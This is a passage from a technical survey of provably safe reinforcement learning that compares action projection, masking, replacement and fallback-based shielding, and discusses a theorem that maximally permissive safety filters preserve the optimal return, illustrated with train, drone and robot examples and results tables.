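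- **Projection in the policy.** The critic learns the value of safe actions only. To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope by the derivative of the projection. That derivative is zero in the lost direction, however accurate the critic is.

They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. For A2C, whose policy picks actions at random and whose critic values only states, even the updates are identical. Such algorithms do not need the derivative of the projection, because they raise the probability of proposals that turned out better than expected. But if all the proposals they try lead to the same safe action, they too learn nothing about how to improve in that direction.

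There are three common remedies. The first is a reward penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action and the action taken, which makes the critic's value estimates rise towards the safe set. The second, a distance loss, adds the same quantity to the policy's training objective, but it can only bring proposals to the edge of the set. For cases where projection is part of the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a third remedy, a second critic that predicts the sum of future penalties.

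They compared these designs on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. The table gives the average return for TD3, whose policy is deterministic. The last three columns show the return with the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | In environment | In policy | In environment, with penalty | In policy, with distance loss | In policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
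| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation between obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, projection in the policy did worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its runs did not converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment design on every task in a statistical test, but the returns varied widely between runs. It also took about 4 to 12 times as long to train, because every update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem.

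The best remedy depended on where the best safe action lies in the set. In navigation, the shortest path passes close to the obstacles, so that action is on the edge and the distance loss is enough. Balancing a pendulum or drone usually requires an action inside the set, which the penalty critic can reach.

The penalty weight matters as much as the design. On the pendulum, the return of TD3 with projection in the environment dropped from −11.5 to −45.5 when the penalty weight was 2. With A2C, a weight of 0.5 improved the return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. In navigation, every remedy made A2C worse.

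### Differentiable safeguards

A differentiable simulator can compute how the reward changes with each action, so the agent doesn't have to estimate this from samples. The gradient then passes through the safeguard at every step. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) study which safeguards keep the gradient usable. They prove that projection onto a zonotope always removes at least one direction of the gradient when the proposed action is unsafe.

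Stolz and colleagues introduced the ray mask, which preserves every direction. It moves an action along the line to the centre of the safe set, multiplying its distance from the centre by the distance to the safe limit divided by the distance to the available limit. For the train, the centre is −0.625, the safe limit is 0.375 above it and the available limit is 1.125 above it, so the ratio is one third. The proposal 0.3 becomes about −0.32. The slope in the direction of the move also shrinks to a third, and the safe proposal −0.5 changes to about −0.58.

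Walter and colleagues modify the ray mask in several ways. A hyperbolic version barely changes safe actions and moves unsafe ones close to the edge of the admissible set. In the train example, it turns 0.3 into about −0.25 and leaves −0.5 almost unchanged. Its gradient is small for unsafe proposals, so Walter and colleagues add a distance loss to compensate.

Another modification, the passthrough, computes the safe action as usual but learns as if the mask had left the action unchanged. This is fast, but it can settle on the wrong action. Suppose both action variables range from −1 to 1, the second is safe only from −0.2 to 0.2, and the reward is highest at (1, 1). The best safe action is (1, 0.2), but the passthrough settles at (0.2, 0.2), where the line from the centre to (1, 1) leaves the safe set.

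They tested the safeguards on a pendulum, a drone and a building's energy system, with ten random seeds for each setting. In unsafe training, the algorithm that uses simulator gradients found the best policies for the pendulum and the drone but did much worse on the energy task, which they attribute to noise in that task. They report that training with the safeguards gave returns at least as high as unsafe training did.

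### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three approaches on a pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same invariant set throughout and tested five algorithm variants with ten random seeds. No safeguarded run violated the safety requirement. On the drone task, the three algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% without safeguards.

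Replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward across the five variants during training on the drone task. But rewards differed widely between algorithms, as the results for the finished policies show. In those results, the agents stored their own proposed actions without a penalty, and values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Linear mask |
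|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, finite list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN, finite list of actions | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Each method performs best with at least one algorithm, and many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. For example, the masked DQN's average of −0.15 has a standard deviation of 0.16. The methods differ even less on the pendulum, where most combinations, including unprotected ones, ended near −0.07.

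The methods differed more clearly in how often the safeguard stepped in. With SAC, the fifth variant, projection changed the action in 52% of steps and random replacement in 5%. The train example suggests that this is because projection leaves the system at the edge of its invariant set, where the next proposed action is likely to be unsafe too. Numerical errors also sometimes left the projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so it needed a backup. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against projection unless the user already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

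### Masks for sets that are not boxes

The linear mask in that comparison works only if the safe set is an axis-aligned box with the same centre as the set of available actions. Stolz and colleagues designed and tested three masks for other convex sets: the ray mask, a generator mask and a distributional mask. With the generator mask, the agent picks the multipliers of a zonotope's generators. The distributional mask cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the safe set.

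Each mask affects learning differently. PPO's update depends on how the probability of an action changes with the network's weights. The ray mask does not depend on these weights, so PPO's usual formula still works, and it makes no difference whether the mask is part of the policy or the environment.

With the generator mask, different multipliers can produce the same action. In the earlier example of two rotor thrusts, the multipliers (0, 1, 1) and (1/9, 0, 0) both give (0.55, 0.55), so the gradient must use the probability of the resulting thrusts. With the distributional mask, the gradient should include a correction for the probability mass that the mask removes. Stolz and colleagues omit this correction because it is too hard to compute, and they suspect that the resulting bias slows learning.

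They trained PPO with each mask on four tasks, using ten random seeds. The table shows average returns.

| Task | Share of actions permitted | No safeguard | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point avoiding an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Two-rotor drone | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
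| Drone with 4 action variables | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,443 | not run |

Masking clearly outperforms replacement on the obstacle and walking tasks, and the two perform about equally on the drones. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues infer that masking does better than replacement if the share of permitted actions is not too small. The walking robot does not fit this pattern, since it has the smallest share of permitted actions and the largest gap between the two methods. However, its set of permitted actions never changes, whereas the sets in the other tasks depend on the state.

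They recommend the ray and generator masks. The generator mask did worse than the ray mask on the walking robot, probably because the agent had to choose 36 multipliers to control six joints. In a preliminary test with 12 generators, it did better than the ray mask.

### Why the rankings disagree

Krasowski and colleagues ranked replacement above masking, while Stolz and colleagues found the reverse on two of their tasks. These experiments use the word "mask" for different functions. A box fits a slanted safe set badly, as with the two rotor thrusts, so a linear mask's poor result may be due to the box.

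The ranking of the methods also depends on the learning algorithm and on which action is stored. Storing the executed action badly hurt PPO with replacement but made little difference to TD3, so a comparison that stores only one kind of action favours some methods. Stolz and colleagues used only PPO, so their experiment cannot show how the masks would work with TD3's deterministic policy.

The studies also differ in tuning. Stolz and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each mask and task, with 50 trials each, whereas Markgraf and colleagues and Walter and colleagues tuned their algorithms for unsafe training and kept those settings for all safeguards. Separate tuning shows what each method can achieve, while shared settings show how well it works when added without retuning.

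The location of the best action also matters. In most of these tasks the goal is to balance a pendulum or a drone near the middle of its invariant set, so reward and safety rarely conflict, and an agent loses little if replacement moves it away from the edge. A train that has to keep to a timetable would often do best at the edge, and replacing its action with full braking would then delay it more than projection would.

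None of these experiments compares all the methods under the same conditions. Stolz and colleagues did not test projection, and Markgraf and colleagues tested only projection. Walter and colleagues compare projection with ray masks, but for agents that learn through a differentiable simulator. Krasowski and colleagues say it is unclear whether their ranking carries over to more complex tasks. All four papers have authors at the Technical University of Munich and use similar small tasks.

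The choice of method often depends on what the safety check can compute in time. Discrete masking has to check every action in the list, and a continuous mask or random replacement needs a description of the safe set. A fallback only requires checking the proposed action and having one action known to be safe, so it may be the only method fast enough for a complex system.

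## How the size of the permitted set affects learning

The comparisons of masking, replacement and projection mostly gave every method the same permitted set. The size of that set bears on the common belief that a safety filter (any component that blocks or changes unsafe actions) reduces performance. This belief combines several separate effects. An unsafe policy may earn more reward, as a train does if it ignores a signal and arrives early. An agent may need time to learn to work with a filter. A filter may also forbid safe actions that the best safe policy would take. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter with the largest permitted set never has this last effect, so an agent trained with it can do as well as the best safe policy.

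### The theorem on permissive filters

They start from a safety-critical Markov decision process, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a set of failure states. The agent maximises its expected return under the condition

Pr[ the run never enters a failure state ] = 1.

A policy that crashes even once in a billion runs does not meet the safety condition. A policy meets it from every state in the largest controlled invariant set, C*, exactly when it chooses only from A(s), the actions admissible in state s under C*.

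The filtered process is the same system with a filter φ built into the environment. The agent proposes an action a, the system executes φ(s, a), and the agent observes the resulting reward and next state. It needs no knowledge of the filter. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if, in every state of C*,

- φ(s, a) lies in A(s) for every available action a, and
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a already lies in A(s).

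They also assume that C* is not empty, that every training run starts in it, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the system nor the rewards change over time.

The proof compares two equations. The best safe return V from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state. In the filtered process the maximum runs over all available actions, but the system executes φ(s, a). As a varies over the available actions, φ(s, a) takes every value in A(s) and no others, so the two maxima are equal. For the train at 20 m/s and 215 metres from e, for example, projection turns proposals from −1 to 0.5 into exactly the admissible accelerations from −1 to about −0.25. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best filtered return equals the best safe return. An optimal policy for the filtered process, run through the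 same filter, is therefore an optimal safe policy.

The argument does not depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Projection and a braking fallback have the same best return, even though agents learn differently with each. A linear mask changes safe proposals, which violates the second condition, but it can still produce every admissible action when the set is an interval, so its best return is also the same.

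### What the experiments test

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In Goal, the car must reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it must drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall. The car's observation has 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback and a safety estimate.

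One filter relies on the safety estimate alone. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car comes to rest without a violation. All methods trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds. The simulating filter had no violations on either task. The estimate-based filter had some, but fewer than both unfiltered baselines. Final returns with the filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines, and on Circle the simulating filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher return.

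These results support the practical recipe more than the theorem. Neither filter is perfect, and the best safe return on these tasks is unknown. The violation counts cover only task training, not the additional two million simulated steps used to train the fallback. The tasks also involve little conflict between reward and safety, since the circle lies inside the wall and a direct path to the goal often avoids the pillars.

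*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which reward and safety conflict sharply. The agent chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1 for a point on a line. The point must stay within 1 of the origin, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. A formula gives the best safe controller, so the reward lost with each filter is measurable.

| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
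| Best safe controller, from the formula | −219.37 | 100% |
| Trained through an exact barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| Trained through a learned filter (FAITH) | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learned filter, but task policy trained without it | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| Trained through a crude barrier function, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Trained through the same barrier function, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

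The exact filter loses almost no return, as the theorem predicts, while the cautious crude one loses about 10%. Unsafe behaviour achieves a much higher return (last row), and no filter can recover that difference. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the learned filter raised the share of safe walking runs from 80.4% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A cruder filter with the same safety rate kept 86% to 90%, depending on its setting. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover their deployed controller, because a learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

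Other results also suggest that the loss in reward depends on the filter. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports no violations on an earlier version of the benchmark, with 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe learning methods, so any loss is within the noise. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in an ablation on a cart-pole task, a working filter that restricted the agent too much weakened control.

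### A doorway that a cautious filter closes

The largest set can rarely be computed. Oh and colleagues note that computing it on a grid does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Most provable methods therefore use a smaller controlled invariant set. By the same proof, training then finds the best policy that the smaller set permits, which may be much worse than the best safe policy.

Suppose a delivery robot is 0.6 metres wide and its steering can be off by up to 0.1 metres to either side, so it needs 0.8 metres of clear width. All its customers are behind a doorway 1 metre wide, and it earns a reward only for deliveries.

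| Steering error the filter assumes | Width required | Doorway | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m (correct) | 0.8 m | Open | Full |
| 0.15 m | 0.9 m | Open | Full |
| 0.25 m | 1.1 m | Closed | Zero |

With the last filter, the agent gets no reward however long it trains. The filter in the middle row also forbids some safe actions, such as driving very close to a wall, but this does not reduce the achievable reward because the best policy does not need them. A filter is thus permissive enough if it allows the best safe policy's action in every state that policy visits. The volume of the permitted set is only a rough guide to its value, since removing just 1% of the volume can eliminate all of the reward.

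### Other limits of the theorem

If the model uses a normal distribution for wind, gusts of any strength are possible, and C* is empty for most vehicles. A designer then has to truncate the distribution or accept a small risk, as with probabilistic invariant sets.

Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. They prove that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered problem if conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold. Such proofs mostly cover algorithms that store a value for each state and action, not neural networks. A learner may therefore get stuck below the best return even if that return is attainable in principle, for instance because projection turns many proposals into the same permitted action. A smaller permitted set could speed up early learning, because there is less to explore, and still lower the final return.

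**Training without the filter.** A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter then changes. In a car task, Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 19.2 with the filter in training and 9.0 without it. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) proves that adding a filter to a fixed policy lowers its return by at most

√2 γ ε √δ / (1 − γ)².

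Here ε bounds how much better or worse any single action is than the policy's average, and δ bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, so the bound is uninformative. Projection can also make δ infinite, because it gives a positive probability to an acceleration of exactly −0.25, the edge of the train's permitted set, while a policy that draws from a continuous range picks that value with probability zero.

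The theorem assumes that the model and the list of failures are correct. Training can make an error in the model more harmful, because an agent whose reward lies beyond the boundary learns to stay right next to it. The filter also prevents only the failures on the list. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, someone pushes the humanoid near a protected area, and only entering the area counts as unsafe. The robot learned to fall away from the area, and its return was 80, compared with 123 without a filter. Zhang and colleagues intended this behaviour, but a designer who forgot to list falling as a failure would get it too.

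**Other agents.** If an opponent is also learning, the environment changes over time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player zero-sum games and proves that when both players have perfect filters, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy. This result does not cover opponents willing to break the safety rules.

### Sets built from one fallback

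A permitted set is commonly obtained without computing an invariant set in advance by simulating a fallback controller, often called a backup policy. The user supplies the fallback and a small base set that the fallback provably never leaves, such as the states in which a vehicle is at rest. A state is recoverable if the fallback takes the system from that state to the base set within a fixed time, called the horizon, without violating a safety constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) admits the learner's action if the next state is recoverable, and otherwise applies the fallback.

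The recoverable states form a controlled invariant set. If the fallback reaches the base set from x in time, it also does so from the next state on the same path, so the fallback is always an admissible action. The filter needs only a short simulation at each step, with no grid or formula, but the choice of fallback determines the size of the recoverable set. For the train with B = 1 m/s², let the base set contain all states in which the train is stopped short of e.

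| Fallback | Recoverable states | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 1 m/s² | e − p > v²/2 | More than 200 m |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s² | e − p > v² | More than 400 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s², simulated for only 10 s | e − p > v²/2 and v ≤ 10 | No distance is enough |

Full braking with a long enough horizon gives the largest invariant set. Gentle braking doubles the required distance. With the short horizon, the train is never allowed to exceed 10 m/s, even with 50 kilometres of clear track, because above that speed it could not stop within the simulated time.

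For most systems, no single fallback manoeuvre is best everywhere. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of stopping the vehicle, which works only if the obstacle is far enough away. A filter that relies on this fallback also forbids approaches from which the vehicle could have swerved. CESAR's fallbacks have the same limitation, which it reduces by allowing more switches between actions.

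*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related source of caution. These filters allow an action only if the fallback would work afterwards, even when continuing would be safe. Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 23.5 metres from a junction 10 metres wide, which it must leave within 3 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres to stop. After another 0.1 seconds only 22 metres would remain, so a filter with a braking fallback makes it brake now, even though it would clear the junction in 2.2 seconds if it kept its speed. A method called gatekeeper handles this case by simulating longer stretches of the learner's plan before the fallback takes over. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the learner's action unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more states.

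If the model is learned from data, the simulation is uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore accepts states from which the fallback recovers with high probability, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

### Learning the fallback to enlarge the set

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the fallback before the task policy. The user provides a small base set around a resting or steady state, and a linear controller that provably keeps the system inside it. The fallback then learns to reach the base set. Its reward is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero otherwise. This favours fallbacks that recover quickly, which can therefore reach the base set from more states within the horizon.

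The learned fallback doesn't need its own proof, because the filter simulates it from the current state before relying on it. A bad fallback shrinks the recoverable set but does not make it unsafe. In the second phase, the task policy learns through a projection layer, which finds the nearest action that satisfies barrier conditions along the simulated fallback path. Yun and colleagues prove that the best policy of this kind is safe and is the best among those the fallback can certify. It is the best safe policy overall only if the fallback can certify the best safe policy.

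The two test tasks have target paths that deliberately leave the safe set. In the first, the target path for a vehicle with three state variables swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the second, the target path for a quadrotor with ten state variables is a loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but the quadrotor must stay under a 3-metre ceiling. Each method was trained ten times, and each trained policy was tested in 1,000 runs.

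| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fallback | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Hand-designed fallback | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| SAC with a large penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
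| SAC-Lagrangian, average-cost limit of zero | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO, average-cost limit of zero | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence on the size of the set, because only the fallback differs between them. The learned fallback recovered from 33% of the vehicle's test states, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one, and from 84% of the quadrotor's, compared with 60%. Near the ceiling, where the task needs room, it recovered from 69% of states, compared with 36%. With the learned fallback, the errors fell by 45% for the vehicle and 56% for the quadrotor. The vehicle's speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s, because sideways error has about 19 times as much weight in the reward.

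With a horizon of three seconds instead of one, the vehicle's learned set covered 98.18% of the largest invariant set, measured on a grid at one speed. The quadrotor has too many variables for this comparison, so nobody knows how much of its largest set the fallback recovers.

Yun and colleagues also tested the projection layer separately, using their most accurate quadrotor policy. Without the layer, the policy broke through the ceiling in every run, so the agent had learned to rely on the layer instead of avoiding the ceiling itself. When they added the layer to a policy trained without it, every run was safe, but training through the layer gave errors that were 41% to 45% smaller.

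Training for the quadrotor took about 13.5 hours in total on one graphics card, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds. The guarantee holds only if the model is known and deterministic, the system starts in the recoverable set, and updates are frequent enough. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware.

### Limits on average cost

The last two rows of the table use a weaker requirement. A constrained Markov decision process gives each violation a cost and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a shortcut that crashes in one run out of 100 is acceptable. A permitted set forbids that shortcut, however high its reward. As Wu and colleagues point out, the expected cost also depends on the training conditions, so a policy may stay within its budget against familiar opponents and exceed it against a new one.

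With a budget of zero, the two requirements are equivalent in theory, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. However, the learning algorithms meet the budget only approximately. In Yun and colleagues' tests, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO both had a budget of zero, and 30% to 70% of their runs were unsafe. These methods have the advantage that they need no model or invariant set, and they still make sense when disturbances make it impossible to guarantee safety.

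Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, learn from data which states are dangerous. Their feasible set contains the states from which the current policy stays safe forever. It therefore changes as the policy changes, whereas C* depends only on the system and the requirement. They describe it with a function F between 0 and 1, which satisfies

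F(x) = s(x) + γ (1 − s(x)) E[F(x′)],

where s(x) is zero in safe states and grows with the size of a violation. F(x) is zero exactly when the policy never leaves the safe set from x. A neural network learns F from recorded transitions.

Each update has one direction that raises the return and another that lowers the average of F over starting states. When they conflict, the CCPO method removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines the remainders. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, such an update improves both quantities. Under further conditions, the average risk gets close to the lowest that the chosen form of policy allows. These results describe training progress and don't guarantee that any particular run is safe. The agent may crash while learning, and the lowest achievable risk may not be zero.

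In an emergency-braking task, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 test states, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39.44% above the optimum. The next table shows results from the last tenth of training on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Violation rate, CCPO | Violation rate, CPO | Return, CCPO | Return, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
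| PointGoal | 4.91% | 50.17% | 23.7 | 22.4 |
| CarGoal | 0.48% | 46.89% | 28.6 | 12.7 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.30% | 4.79% | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.49% | 26.12% | 13.9 | 17.7 |

CCPO greatly reduces violations, often without losing return, but a violation rate of 0.3% still means about three unsafe episodes in a thousand. Learning F precisely enough to remove them is difficult because discounting makes distant accidents contribute very little to F. If s(x) is 1 in unsafe states and the policy is certain to crash after N steps, F equals γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, a crash 10 steps away gives 0.90, but one 500 steps away gives only 0.007, which a network can easily approximate as zero. By the time the estimate is clearly above zero, a train with weak brakes may already be too close to stop.
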